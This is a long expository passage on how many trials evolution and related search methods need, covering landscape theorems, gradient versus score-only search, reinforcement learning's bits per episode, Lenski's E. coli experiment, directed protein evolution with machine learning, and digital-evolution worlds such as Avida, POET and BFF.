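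A student who saw each set of cues together with the correct answer could find the hidden subset by solving linear equations, using not many more than n examples. Selection depends only on the average score. Vitaly Feldman proved in 2008 that Valiant's model is equivalent to learning from such averages alone. So some of evolution's inefficiency comes from not using the details of each life, rather than from having too few lives.

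### Targets without a slope

Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014), in *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, asked how long a population would take to find a gene with a new function. In their model, the gene has L letters, and any sequence that differs from an ideal one in no more than a fraction c of its positions has the new function. All other sequences are equally fit, so the population drifts among them at random.

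A random DNA sequence differs from the ideal in about three quarters of its positions, because each letter has a one in four chance of matching. Most sequences lie near that distance, so a drifting population that gets closer tends to move away again. Let c be the fraction of positions that can differ from the ideal in a sequence that still works. The search time is polynomial in the sequence length L if c is at least ¾, and exponential if c is smaller. For a gene of 1,000 letters that still works with half of them wrong, Chatterjee and colleagues estimate about 10^65 generations, whereas bacteria have had at most 10^14.

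Parallel search doesn't help much. If 10^24 populations searched independently for 10^14 generations, the chance that any succeeded would still be negligible. Chatterjee and colleagues add that recombination speeds up the search by at most a factor proportional to L, which makes little difference when the search time is exponential.

The biologist Claus Wilke objected strongly. Wilke (2014), in *A critique of Chatterjee et al., The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, wrote that the paper "uses lots of math to say little of consequence" and compared its ideas to old creationist arguments. The mathematics is sound as far as it goes, but the assumption of a flat landscape does most of the work. Slides by Pavlogiannis give the condition for a landscape where each step towards the ideal multiplies fitness by r. For DNA, the search takes exponential time if

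c · (1 + r^(N−1)/3) < 1

With no slope, r = 1 and the threshold is the ¾ above. With a slope of 1% per step and a population of 1,000, the threshold falls to c = 0.00014, which is less than one letter in a gene of 1,000. A weak slope that covers the whole landscape therefore removes the problem. The negative result applies to functions that give no advantage until they are largely in place.

Chatterjee and colleagues also suggested how evolution could find such functions. Genomes often duplicate genes by accident. If an existing gene is only k mutations from the new function, each duplicate is another chance to reach it. Most duplicates drift away and never do, but for k = 2 and L = 1,000, about one in 4.5 million reaches the target in its first two mutations, without selection. In general, they prove that L^(k+1) attempts are enough. Evolution can therefore find a new function quickly if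 it has already found a similar one and keeps restarting from it.

### Climbs too long to finish

*Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution* (Kaznatcheev, 2019) argues that on some fitness landscapes a population does not quickly reach even a local peak, where no single mutation improves it, although biologists have traditionally assumed that it does. A string of 100 bits has 2^100 possible values, so a path on which every step raises fitness can be astronomically long if it passes through enough of them. The landscape must also have no shortcuts, and interactions between genes can remove them by making a mutation helpful only after certain others.

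Kaznatcheev proved two main results. First, on some landscapes with a single peak and an uphill path to it from everywhere, a population that adopts one beneficial mutation at a time can't reach the peak in polynomial time. Second, on some more rugged landscapes, no evolutionary process, including those that go downhill or use sex, can quickly reach even a local peak. The second result relies on a standard but unproven conjecture in complexity theory, that finding local optima is hard in general, and it covers versions of the NK model in which each gene's effect depends on only two others.

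A population on such a landscape keeps finding improvements indefinitely, even if the environment never changes. Kaznatcheev offers this as an explanation of open-ended evolution. A landscape that makes an optimum hard to reach therefore doesn't necessarily prevent progress.

Some theories in cognitive science hold that animals make difficult decisions easily because evolution gave them good ready-made shortcuts. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* examines three such theories and proves that finding the right shortcuts is itself intractable. Evolution has an easier task if it only has to select for a general ability to solve problems and can leave the hard work to learning in the brain. The proof concerns finding good solutions reliably in every possible environment, which no real lineage had to do.

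### What a gradient is worth

On OneMax, each score has only 101 possible values, so it carries at most 6.7 bits of information, and any method needs at least 15 trials to identify 100 bits. The (1+1) EA uses about 1,070. If each trial also returned the partial derivatives of the score, which measure how much it would change with each bit separately, a single trial would identify every wrong bit.

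Getting this kind of information from a neural network takes little computation. If a network has d weights, a search that uses only scores can measure the slope in d + 1 trials by changing one weight at a time. The standard method, backpropagation, applies the chain rule backwards from the error and gets all d derivatives in one sweep. This takes about three times as much computation as running the network forwards. For the robot controller with 10,000 weights, that is equivalent to about 3 forward runs instead of 10,001, if the error is differentiable.

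Evolution strategies test random directions instead of measuring every weight. But in d dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the steepest one. The squared cosine of the angle between them averages 1/d, and the improvement from a step of well-chosen length is proportional to that square. A step in a random direction therefore achieves, on average, about 1/d of the improvement of a gradient step.

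*Random Gradient-Free Minimization of Convex Functions* (Nesterov and Spokoiny, 2017) proved that such methods need at most about d times as many iterations as gradient methods on standard classes of convex problems, which have a single valley. *Optimal Rates for Zero-Order Convex Optimization* (Duchi, Jordan and colleagues, 2015) studied noisy problems in which the search can compare two scores at a time. After the same number of steps, the error is larger than a gradient method's by a factor of √d. Since the error falls with the square root of the number of steps, matching the gradient method takes about d times as many. The paper also proved that no method restricted to scores can do substantially better in the worst case.

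#### When few directions matter

The penalty depends on the number of directions that affect the score, which can be far smaller than the number of weights. Suppose only 20 combinations of the robot's 10,000 weights affect how it walks. A random perturbation of all 10,000 weights then changes the score only through its random components along those 20 combinations. The scores are the same as they would be for a problem with 20 weights, so the penalty is about 20, even if no one has identified which combinations matter.

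Salimans and colleagues made this point with a regression problem in which every input appears twice. This doubles the number of weights, but an evolution strategy behaves exactly as before once the programmer rescales the noise and the step size.

There is evidence that trained networks are often like this. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Li, Farkhoor and colleagues, 2018) trained a digit classifier with 199,210 weights within a random subspace. With only 750 dimensions, the classifier reached 90% of its normal performance. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (Malladi, Gao and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned large pretrained models using only scores. Its analysis replaces d with a measure of how many directions have substantial curvature. This may also be why evolution strategies can work on models with billions of weights. The exception is most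 plausible for a model that already has most of the ability in question. A random network has everything to learn, so it probably has many more directions that matter.

### One bit per episode

Reinforcement learning uses gradients, but its information about the task comes from the reward. If the reward is only pass or fail and the system passes a fraction p of its attempts, one attempt provides at most

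H(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is 1 bit at a pass rate of 50%, 0.47 at 10%, 0.08 at 1% and 0.01 at 0.1%. A life that ends with or without offspring has the same limit. If the attempt is a long piece of reasoning or several hours of work with software, the system does a great deal of computation for that one bit.

By contrast, a system that trains on a written solution gets the correct answer for every token (a word or part of one). If each token provides one bit of information on average, a solution of 1,000 tokens provides 1,000 bits.

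Several people discussed this difference in 2025, as AI companies spent more of their computing on reinforcement learning. Toby Ord, in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, estimated that the change reduces the information a model can learn per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. Dwarkesh Patel, in *RL is even more information inefficient than you thought*, emphasised that a model with a very low pass rate learns almost nothing from each attempt, even though this is when it has most to learn.

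*LoRA Without Regret*, by John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab, gives some experimental support for the limit. They trained a language model on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which supplies at most 320,000 bits, so by their reasoning a small number of adjustable weights should be enough to store what the model learns. They found that training about 3 million added weights worked as well as training all 8 billion. This agrees with the limit but doesn't prove it, since adjusting the weights in only a few directions might be enough for other reasons.

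Bits per episode is open to good objections as a measure of efficiency. Most of the bits in ordinary text concern details such as word choice, whereas a reward bit concerns what the trainer wants to improve. The limit also applies only to the reward. An agent that reads error messages or watches the results of its actions receives far more information, and some training methods use it. Rewards for intermediate steps raise the limit. Ord's factor therefore compares amounts of information rather than useful learning, and the difference in useful learning is probably smaller.

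Reinforcement learning still has an advantage over evolution. It can trace its actions back to the weights, so it doesn't have to search over every weight to use its one bit of feedback. Scarce feedback and blind changes both slow evolution.

The starting point also matters in reinforcement learning. If a correct answer consists of ten particular tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, an untrained model has about one chance in 10^47 of producing it, so reinforcement learning would never begin. Training on text raises that chance to perhaps one in ten. Reinforcement learning can then make many attempts from a point close to the answer, much as repeated gene duplication does in Chatterjee and colleagues' model.

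### What the theorems leave open about real landscapes

A worst-case theorem proves that hard landscapes exist, but doesn't show how common they are. Kaznatcheev suggests candidates, from single genes to complex organisms, and calls the frequency of hard landscapes in nature an open empirical question. Landscapes in other models look easier. In a model of bacterial drug resistance, *Predictable properties of fitness landscapes induced by adaptational tradeoffs* finds that uphill paths lead from the original strain to every peak, although a population often ends up on a peak that isn't the highest.

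The theorems also concern the time needed to reach a peak or a chosen target. Evolution had no target, and an animal only has to do better than its competitors. Biologists can study only the abilities that evolution found, so the observed record is biased towards problems that were easy enough for evolution to solve.

Real organisms can also change the search space. *The emergence of eukaryotes as an evolutionary algorithmic phase transition* interprets the origin of complex cells as such a change. On this interpretation, new genes became harder to find as genes grew longer, until evolution moved to a different kind of solution and the search became easier again. The paper doesn't demonstrate this, but a theorem about strings of fixed length and meaning can't describe such a change.

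A rough calculation by the engineer Alok Raj shows how strongly estimates depend on the unknown shape of the landscape. In *Evolution and the structure of learning agents*, Raj (2012) supposed that evolution had to find C bits to produce a human-like learner and that each improvement required R new bits at once. His formula for the total effort is ½ · 2^R · κ · C²/R, where κ is the effort needed to test one bit's worth of ability. With 400 million bits, a billion individuals at a time, up to 25 years per test and R = 30, evolution would take 170 million years. Raj chose R to match the size of the population, so the result's resemblance to Earth's history is less reassuring than it looks. With the same population, his formula gives about 250,000 years for R = 20 and 130 billion for R = 40. Nobody has measured R for the steps that led to intelligence.

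## What living populations achieve in the laboratory

Biologists can count trials directly when a gain is small enough to evolve in a laboratory. The longest count comes from the Long-Term Evolution Experiment, which Richard Lenski began in February 1988 with twelve flasks of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*.

Lenski describes the procedure in *Revisiting the Design of the Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Escherichia coli*. Each population descends from a single cell of the same strain. Every day, researchers move 0.1 ml of the culture into 9.9 ml of fresh medium, where the bacteria multiply until they run out of glucose. This hundredfold growth takes about 6.6 doublings, or generations, and ends with about 5 × 10^8 cells in the flask. The strain has no known means of exchanging genes, so each population relies on its own mutations. If every new cell counts as a trial, one flask runs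 about 5 × 10^8 trials a day, or about 75 million per generation on average.

The populations had reached 75,000 generations by 2022, when Lenski passed the experiment to Jeffrey Barrick at the University of Texas. Barrick's group took it to 82,000, according to Michigan State University's *'Evolution under a microscope' going strong at MSU* (2025). Barrick then moved back to Michigan State and restarted the experiment there on 10 September 2025, according to the timeline in the university's *Evolution in Action*. The populations usually gain about 2,400 generations a year.

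### A fitness curve that keeps rising

The laboratory freezes a sample of each population every 500 generations, and the bacteria revive when they thaw. Researchers can therefore mix evolved bacteria with an ancestor or another reference strain, let the two compete for the same glucose, and divide one growth rate by the other. The result is relative fitness, w. Two formulas describe how it rises with the number of generations, t, when the reference is the ancestor:

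hyperbolic: w = 1 + 0.7007t/(t + 4431)

power law: w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.095

Both curves flatten, but the hyperbola approaches a ceiling of about 1.70 and the power law has no ceiling.

| Generation | Hyperbolic | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.22 | 1.26 |
| 40,000 | 1.63 | 1.66 |
| 60,000 | 1.65 | 1.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.70 | 2.25 |

Both formulas were fitted to data from the first 50,000 generations. *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015) tested them with more than 1,100 new competitions, using the nine populations that still suit the standard test. Average fitness rose by 5.1% between generations 40,000 and 60,000, while the hyperbola predicted 1.3% and the power law 3.9%. All nine populations improved in both halves of that period, so fitness had not levelled off by generation 60,000, though there could still be a ceiling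 at some higher level.

Later improvements have required many more new cells, though. Under the power law, the first 2,000 generations raised fitness by 26% and took about 1.5 × 10^11 new cells per flask. Generations 40,000 to 60,000 took ten times as many and raised fitness by 5%. Each percentage point therefore took about 50 times as many new cells as in the first 2,000 generations.

Lenski and colleagues give two reasons for the slowdown. A beneficial mutation helps less in a bacterium that is already fit. Lineages with different beneficial mutations also compete, and because they can't combine their mutations through sex, one lineage tends to eliminate the others as it spreads. Lenski argues that, because of this competition, the supply of mutations does not limit the speed of adaptation in large asexual populations. A smaller population would probably have adapted nearly as fast, so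 the gains probably required fewer trials than the number of cells in the experiment.

The curve also measures competitive ability, which is narrower than general improvement. The evolved populations are better than the ancestor at taking glucose from a competitor, but according to *The stagnation paradox*, they yield fewer cells than the ancestor when each grows alone.

### Citrate: one flask in twelve

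The medium also contains citrate, which helps the cells take up iron. It is a potential food, far more plentiful than glucose, but *E. coli* can't grow on it when oxygen is present. Microbiologists use this inability to help define the species. In 2003, after about 31,500 generations, bacteria in one flask had begun to use citrate. None of the other eleven populations had done so by generation 75,000.

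In *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* (2012), Blount, Barrick and colleagues worked out what had happened by sequencing 29 clones, each grown from one cell. *E. coli* already has a gene for a protein that carries citrate into the cell, but the gene is off when oxygen is present. A copying error duplicated a stretch of 2,933 DNA letters and put a second copy of the gene next to a promoter (a genetic on-switch) that works when oxygen is present.

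The rearrangement gave little benefit at first. When Blount and colleagues built it into a related clone that couldn't use citrate, the bacteria took more than 60 hours after the glucose ran out to start growing on citrate, and the daily transfer would have come long before that. The clone still had a competitive advantage of 1%. Cells later gained extra copies of the segment, which made them much better at using citrate. After generation 33,000 these cells dominated the flask, and the total population grew several-fold.

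#### Replaying the history

Citrate use might have come from a very rare mutation that could have happened at any time, or it might have required earlier mutations. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, tested this by reviving 270 clones from the frozen samples, taken at different points in the population's history, and letting them evolve again. Thirteen clones, all from generation 20,000 or later, produced a total of 17 citrate users.

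In the 2012 study, Blount and colleagues grouped most of these clones by their branch of the family tree. In the branch that had originally evolved citrate use, 8 of 37 clones evolved it again, compared with 4 of 152 in two other branches that lived alongside it. The researchers inferred at least two preparatory mutations, one before the branches split and one in the successful branch. When they put many copies of the new gene arrangement into the ancestor, it grew on citrate, but poorly, which suggests that the earlier mutations made the final one more useful.

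Timing may also have mattered. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, link the innovation to a lineage that kept its potential to adapt until competition in the flask eased.

#### Counting the cells

At 6.6 generations a day, 31,500 generations take about 4,770 days. Each day adds 4.95 × 10^8 new cells, so the successful flask had produced about 2.4 × 10^12 cells when citrate use appeared. This is probably well below the number typically needed, because it counts only the flask that succeeded. The other eleven produced about 6.2 × 10^13 cells by generation 75,000 without evolving citrate use. Together, the twelve flasks had one success in about 6 × 10^13 cells. Because this estimate rests on a single success, the true average could easily be several times lower or more than ten times higher.

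Blount and colleagues estimated that the ancestor mutated to use citrate at a rate below 3.6 × 10^-13 per cell per generation, or less than once in 2.8 × 10^12 new cells. By a rough estimate, the ancestor would have produced at most about one citrate user in the time the successful flask took to evolve the trait. A lone mutant with an advantage of only 1% would probably have died out by chance.

The innovation put an existing gene under different control and needed no new protein, much like the duplicated genes in Chatterjee and colleagues' model, which start a few mutations from the target. Even so, the innovation took trillions of cells. Researchers have studied the same question in digital organisms, whose histories they can replay far more often.

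### Directed evolution of proteins

Chemists use the same procedure on single proteins, but they choose the parents themselves. They start with a protein that already does a little of what they want, make many mutated copies of its gene, and put the copies into microbes, which produce the variant proteins. They then measure how well each variant works and use the best as the parent for the next round.

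Some activity must be present at the start, because otherwise every variant scores zero and the scores can't guide the search. *Machine Learning for Protein Engineering* notes that many projects fail at this stage.

Two methods of making the variants are common. In error-prone PCR, an inaccurate copying reaction scatters random mutations across the gene. In site-saturation mutagenesis, the chemist picks one position in the protein and tries all 19 alternative amino acids there.

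The number of variants tested per round depends on how hard they are to measure. If each one needs its own chemical analysis, a round may cover tens or hundreds, usually in plastic plates with 96 wells. A large screen in plates covers one or two thousand. Machines that sort microscopic droplets, each containing one variant, can test hundreds of thousands. Most variants don't work. *Physics-Informed Artificial Intelligence Design of Picomolar Nanobodies* (2026) reports that the share that do in traditional campaigns is often less than 0.1%.

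These numbers are small compared with the 75 million new cells per generation in one of Lenski's flasks. Directed evolution can work with fewer because every mutation falls in the gene of interest, the chemist measures the wanted property directly, and a good variant is unlikely to be lost by chance.

### Adding a model to the loop

Plain directed evolution keeps the best variant and makes little use of the other measurements. In the machine-learning version, researchers train a model on all the measurements, including those from failed variants, and use it to choose which variants to test next.

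Yang, Lal and colleagues (2025), in *Active learning-assisted directed evolution*, tried this on an enzyme from a heat-loving microbe. They wanted it to make the *cis* version of a product through a reaction unknown in nature, but the starting enzyme mostly made the *trans* version. They chose five positions in the enzyme's active site, which allow 20^5, or 3.2 million, combinations of amino acids. None of the single changes at these positions helped much, and neither did combining the best ones, so a search that made one change at a time had no obvious way forward.

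The first round tested 216 random variants with changes at all five positions. An ensemble of five neural networks learned to predict the outcome from the amino acids. An algorithm then used their predictions, and the uncertainty in them, to pick 90 more variants. Nearly a third of these beat the best of the random variants. After another round of 90, the yield of the desired product had risen from 12% to 93%. The campaign had tested 396 distinct variants, about 0.01% of the possible combinations.

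Yang and colleagues did not run a full campaign of plain directed evolution alongside this one, but they estimate that it would have needed about five rounds and more screening. They compared the two methods directly only in simulations, using two other proteins for which earlier experiments had measured nearly all 160,000 combinations at four positions. The model-guided search generally reached higher fitness than the average plain search. But it tested 480 variants, while a plain search that tries every alternative at four positions in turn needs only 76. A laboratory making random mutants would have to screen many duplicates to cover those 76, so the gap in effort is smaller in practice. Even so, the simulations don't show which method gains more fitness per variant tested.

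#### The same enzyme, with and without a model

Thomas, Belanger and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison in *Engineering of highly active and diverse nuclease enzymes* (2024), published in *Cell Systems* in 2025 as *Engineering highly active nuclease enzymes with machine learning and high-throughput screening*. The enzyme, NucB, cuts up DNA and could help to clear bacterial films from wounds, but it loses about 80% of its activity at the neutral pH of a wound. Both campaigns tried to improve its activity at that pH, starting from the same library of random mutants and using the same droplet-sorting machine.

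| | Plain directed evolution | Model-guided |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct variants in the first generation | at least 211,000 | 9,400 |
| Later generations | two, by selection and random mutation | two, mostly designed by models |
| Best activity after three generations, relative to natural NucB | 12 times | 19 times |

The model-guided campaign produced a better enzyme with roughly a tenth as many variants, about 23,000 in all. It started with fewer because a model needs a reliable activity score for each variant, which takes more DNA sequencing.

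Most of the improvement came before any model was used. One mutation in the initial random library raised activity eightfold, and both winning enzymes contain it. From there, two more generations multiplied activity by 1.5 without a model and by 2.4 with one. The difference between the winners was statistically significant, but the comparison covered only one campaign of each kind, on one enzyme, and the developers of the model-guided method ran it.

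A fourth generation used larger samples, and this time the comparison was with simple recombination of the best known mutations. Of 1,356 variants from the best model-based method, 84.5% were more active than natural NucB and 3.9% were more active than the eightfold mutant. Among 1,540 recombined variants, the rates were 58% and 0.5%. These results are better evidence than a comparison of the single best variant from each method, and they suggest that the model had learned something about which mutations work together.

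#### Fewer trials, but not always less money

Wittmann (2026), in *Advances in Machine Learning for Directed Evolution*, is unconvinced that such methods have changed the field. He argues that current models predict fitness about as well as simple linear regression, which adds up the effects of single mutations. Chemists already do this when they recombine good mutations. The fourth generation of NucB is a counterexample, and Wittmann accepts that a model can help where mutations interact strongly.

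He also objects to the cost of synthesising DNA for the particular variants a model selects. He calculates from May 2026 prices that the cheapest comparable order of short DNA pieces contains at most 100 variants and costs as much as 14 primers, the short strands that start a copying reaction. Two primers are enough for a whole campaign of error-prone PCR. Running fewer trials therefore saves money only when each measurement is expensive. This was true of Yang and colleagues' enzyme, because every variant needed a chemical analysis. They report that their campaign took less time and screening than a plain one would have.

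### What the models got from nature

The NucB models also used the sequences of about 4,600 natural relatives of the enzyme. Because these relatives had survived natural selection, a model trained on their sequences can be used to identify many mutations that would break the enzyme, without anyone having to make the variants. Thomas and colleagues calculated that discarding the half of their random multi-mutation variants that looked least natural would have lost only about 10% of the working ones. In another test, filtering designs with a model of the relatives raised the share that beat the eightfold mutant from 4.5% to 23.2%.

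The count of 23,000 variants therefore leaves out the natural selection that produced the 4,600 relatives. Nobody knows how many trials that took. The plain campaign also benefited from some of that selection because it started from a natural enzyme, but it had one sequence rather than thousands to compare.

*Low-N Protein Activity Optimization with FolDE* also found this kind of knowledge useful, in simulations on 20 proteins. Its method found 23% more of the top tenth of mutants than the best competing method, mainly because it started with the outputs of a protein language model, a network trained on many natural sequences. The competing methods also used machine learning, so this result doesn't measure the method's advantage over plain directed evolution.

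Yang and colleagues' laboratory campaign is an exception. They gave their networks only the identity of the amino acid at each of the five positions, and the networks learned everything else from the new measurements. The team later found that standard predictors based on evolution or stability correlated little with success, probably because the reaction doesn't occur in nature. Wittmann expects this to be common. He thinks protein language models learn statistical patterns in natural sequences and not the underlying physics, so they are least reliable for functions that evolution never selected. Yang and colleagues still relied on evolution for a stable enzyme that tolerated many mutations, and on earlier research to choose the positions. A similar problem of borrowed knowledge arises when language models propose changes to computer programs.

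### From flasks to brains

These experiments measure how fast populations improve, how often separate populations reach the same result, and how many trials each gain takes. None of the figures carries over easily to animals. A human life, for example, is too different from a bacterial division to count as the same unit of search. About 240,000 generations have passed since the human and chimpanzee lineages split. At 10,000 individuals per generation, that is 2.4 × 10^9 lives, a thousand times fewer than the number of cells produced in the successful flask before its bacteria evolved the ability to use citrate. But most new bacterial cells are exact copies of their parent, whereas a child has about 60 new mutations at an error rate of 10^-8 per DNA letter. Humans also reproduce sexually, which can speed up adaptation.

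The trials are also much simpler than an animal's life. A bacterium has no embryo or nervous system, and a protein in a droplet is tested for only one function. A mutation that affects a brain acts through growth and learning, and its effect on survival may depend on other animals. None of these experiments has produced a new organ or body plan, so they provide no estimate of how many trials that would take.

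Even in Lenski's flasks, the number of new cells needed for a gain depended heavily on the kind of gain. All twelve populations became better at competing for glucose. In the first 2,000 generations, each population accumulated about 7.5 mutations, many of them beneficial, or one for every 2 × 10^10 new cells. The ability to use citrate took about 3,000 times as many cells as one of these mutations, in the same medium and with the same starting strain.

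## What evolved in simulated worlds

Self-copying programs can evolve in a computer's memory much as bacteria evolve in a flask. Researchers can record every mutation, repeat runs and change which traits are rewarded. They have used these simulated worlds to study how complicated abilities evolve, and whether a population left to itself keeps producing new ones.

The ecologist Thomas Ray published the forerunner, Tierra, in 1991. He wrote a program that copied itself, placed it in a virtual computer's memory, and let its mutated descendants compete for memory and processor time. Their only task was to copy themselves. According to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025), the descendants diversified, and some developed parasitism and symbiosis. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues describe the results as interesting but limited.

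### How Avida works

Avida resembles Tierra but also rewards programs for computing something. Each organism is a loop of instructions drawn from a set of 26. A virtual processor executes them in order unless an instruction makes it jump. Some of the instructions copy the loop into new memory, one instruction at a time, then split off the copy as an offspring.

Copying is deliberately unreliable. In the best-known experiment, described in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003), each copied instruction had a 0.25% chance of changing into another one, and each new genome had a 5% chance of gaining an instruction and a 5% chance of losing one. The ancestor had 50 instructions, so these rates gave it an average of 0.225 mutations per birth.

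Processor time serves as food. Every organism receives some in proportion to the length of its genome, and it can get more by solving logic problems. It reads 32-bit strings, combines them and outputs the result. If all 32 bits match the output of a rewarded function, the organism's processor speeds up, so it reproduces faster. An organism can be rewarded only once in its lifetime for each function.

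The only logic instruction is "nand", which returns 0 if both inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. Organisms have to build every other function from it. The reward for a function increases with the number of nands it needs, from a factor of 2 for one nand and 4 for two, up to 32 for EQU, which returns 1 wherever the two inputs agree and needs at least five. Rewards multiply, so an organism that performs all nine rewarded functions gets processor time at about 34 million (2^25) times the basic rate.

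Each new organism takes its parent's cell or a neighbouring one on a grid, and the previous occupant dies. The software doesn't score organisms during a run. *Is information a selectable trait?* (Mirmomeni, Punch and Adami, 2014) notes that they either survive and leave offspring or do not.

### The stepping-stone experiment

Lenski and colleagues started each population with 3,600 copies of an ancestor that could reproduce but perform no logic function. Of its 50 instructions, 15 did the copying and 35 were filler. Each run lasted 15,873 generations, counted at the ancestor's rate of reproduction. A run therefore involved roughly 57 million organisms and 10^10 virtual instructions, which is fewer organisms than in one average generation in a flask of Lenski's bacteria.

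| What earned processor time | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine functions | 23 of 50 |
| All except one or two of the simpler functions (36 versions) | 124 of 360 |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

The populations without intermediate rewards failed even though they tested more genotypes, 21.5 million each compared with 12.2 million for the populations with them. They tested about 1.1 billion in total without a success, which gives only an upper limit on their success rate. Intermediate rewards therefore probably raised the chance of success per genotype at least tenfold, and the true factor could be far larger.

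No single simpler function was essential for EQU to evolve. EQU evolved at least once in each of the 36 versions that left out one or two simpler functions, and each simpler function was missing from at least one of the 23 organisms whose offspring first performed EQU. Those parents performed four to eight simpler functions, with a median of seven. Selection therefore required some useful intermediates, but many different sets of them were sufficient.

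In one population's family tree, EQU appeared after 111 changes of genotype. Of these, 45 raised fitness, 48 had no effect on it and 18 lowered it. The first organism with EQU had 60 instructions, and deleting any one of 35 of them destroyed the function. Of those 35, 22 also served simpler functions. The last mutation changed only one instruction, but it completed a structure that had evolved under selection for other functions.

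The mutation just before EQU first appeared had disabled a simpler function and cut fitness by more than half. Only two individuals ever had the resulting genotype. When Lenski and colleagues reversed the harmful mutation in the first organism to perform EQU, it could no longer perform the function. In 3 of the 23 populations that evolved EQU, the function depended on a preceding mutation that was harmful when it arose. A search that accepted only improvements would have missed these routes, although it might have found others.

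Lenski and colleagues anticipate the complaint that they "stacked the deck" by rewarding functions that EQU could build on. They reply that evolutionary theory requires this, and that EQU never evolved without those rewards. This is a fair defence of Darwin's account of complex organs, but the rewards were unusually large. The smallest doubled the rate of reproduction, whereas citrate use initially gave Lenski's bacteria an advantage of only 1%. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often natural environments reward a usable series of intermediate functions, or how long evolution takes when the rewards are much smaller.

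### Worlds that make their own challenges

Avida's designers chose the rewards in advance. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, built a system that generates tasks as it goes. It trains two-legged walkers in a two-dimensional world, each controlled by a network with about 2,800 weights. A run starts on flat ground and repeats three operations:

1. It makes mutated copies of the obstacle courses whose walkers already do well, with changes to the stumps, gaps and rough ground. It keeps a new course only if the walker that starts on it scores between 50 and 300, where 230 counts as success, and it prefers courses unlike earlier ones.
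2. It improves each walker on its own course with an evolution strategy, using 512 perturbations per step.
3. It tries walkers on one another's courses and replaces any walker that a newcomer beats.

A run of up to 25,200 iterations with 20 active courses took about ten days on 256 processor cores, or 61,000 core-hours. Such a run could include up to 260 million practice walks. Running the small networks for all of them would take at most about 3 × 10^15 FLOP, far less than the processors could do in ten days, so most of the time was presumably spent on physics and other overhead.

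The walkers learned to jump wide gaps, climb over high stumps and descend steep stairs. The same evolution strategy failed when Wang and colleagues applied it directly to some of these courses. On three of them, its best scores in five attempts were 18, 40 and 14. These walkers stopped in front of the first serious obstacle, because they lost 100 points for falling but none for standing still. Wang and colleagues also tried raising the difficulty gradually from flat ground towards a chosen course, with as many training steps as POET used. This often worked on the easier courses but failed on the harder ones.

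Without swapping walkers between courses, POET solved no course in the hardest category. In one case, a walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle on its knees. Its descendant on a course with stumps had to stand up to get over them. When the system moved that descendant back to the flat course, it became a faster walker than the original could have been. As in Avida, solving a different problem produced a useful intermediate.

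The comparison favours POET in one respect, because the test courses came from those POET had already solved. It therefore doesn't show how POET would do on a course somebody else chose. Wang and colleagues accept that POET can't guarantee reaching a particular target.

#### Where POET levelled off

In a longer test reported in *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020), the number of new courses the original POET had created and solved levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. The original POET described each course by a few numbers, such as the range of stump heights, which allowed only a few types of obstacle.

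The enhanced version describes the ground with a small evolving network that takes a horizontal position and returns a height, and that can in principle grow to represent any landscape. The count then rose almost steadily for 60,000 iterations, which took about 12 days on 750 cores, or 216,000 core-hours. It slowed a little after 30,000 iterations. Wang and colleagues attribute the slowdown to harder courses needing more training, but they expect the count to flatten eventually because the world is so simple that the walker will run out of new terrain it can physically cross.

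#### Hide-and-seek

Opponents can also supply new challenges. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes an OpenAI project that trained teams of agents to play hide-and-seek. The hiders learned to build shelters out of movable boxes, and the seekers then learned to use ramps to get over the walls. Baker and colleagues counted six phases of strategy and counter-strategy, although the objective never changed.

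These agents learned by RL, so the result is evidence about the value of changing challenges but provides little evidence about mutation and selection. Six phases is also a short history. Hannun writes that systems trained by self-play usually reach a fixed point if the range of data and of possible models stays the same. The 2019 POET paper similarly argues that competition in an otherwise fixed world will not lead the players of a game to write poetry or invent mathematics, however good they become at the game.

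### Self-copying programs from random code

Tierra and Avida both start with a self-copying program that a person wrote. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tested whether one would arise without a designer. Their main world is a "soup" of 131,072 programs, each starting as a random string of 64 bytes, with no reward for copying. The programming language, BFF, has only ten instructions, so most bytes do nothing. At each step the system joins two programs end to end, runs the result for a limited time and separates the halves. Because programs and data share the same space, a program can overwrite itself or its partner.

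Self-copying programs took over the soup in 40% of runs within 16,000 rounds of interaction. If every program takes part once per round, that is about a billion interactions and at most 9 × 10^12 execution steps. Takeovers were about as common without random mutation. Only 3 in 1,000 runs had a takeover in the first 128 rounds. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that the self-copiers arose more from programs rewriting themselves and one another than from chance.

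#### A simpler explanation

*BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares two authors with the original paper, reached a different conclusion. The earlier team could not reliably recognise a single self-copier, so it watched for takeovers, which misses the many self-copiers that die out early. When it planted a working self-copier in the soup, that program took over within 128 rounds in only 22% of runs. Knierim and colleagues built a detector that runs a program next to random bytes, then runs its copy next to new random bytes, and so on for five generations. This let them count how many programs each method tested before it found a self-copier.

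| How new programs arise | Programs tested per self-copier |
|---|---|
| Interaction in the soup | 5 million |
| Random programs, all bytes equally likely | 29 million |
| Random programs, half of the bytes instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |
| Mutating 1% of bytes at a time, all values equally likely | 440 million |
| Mutating 1% of bytes at a time, half of the new bytes instructions or 64 | 990,000 |

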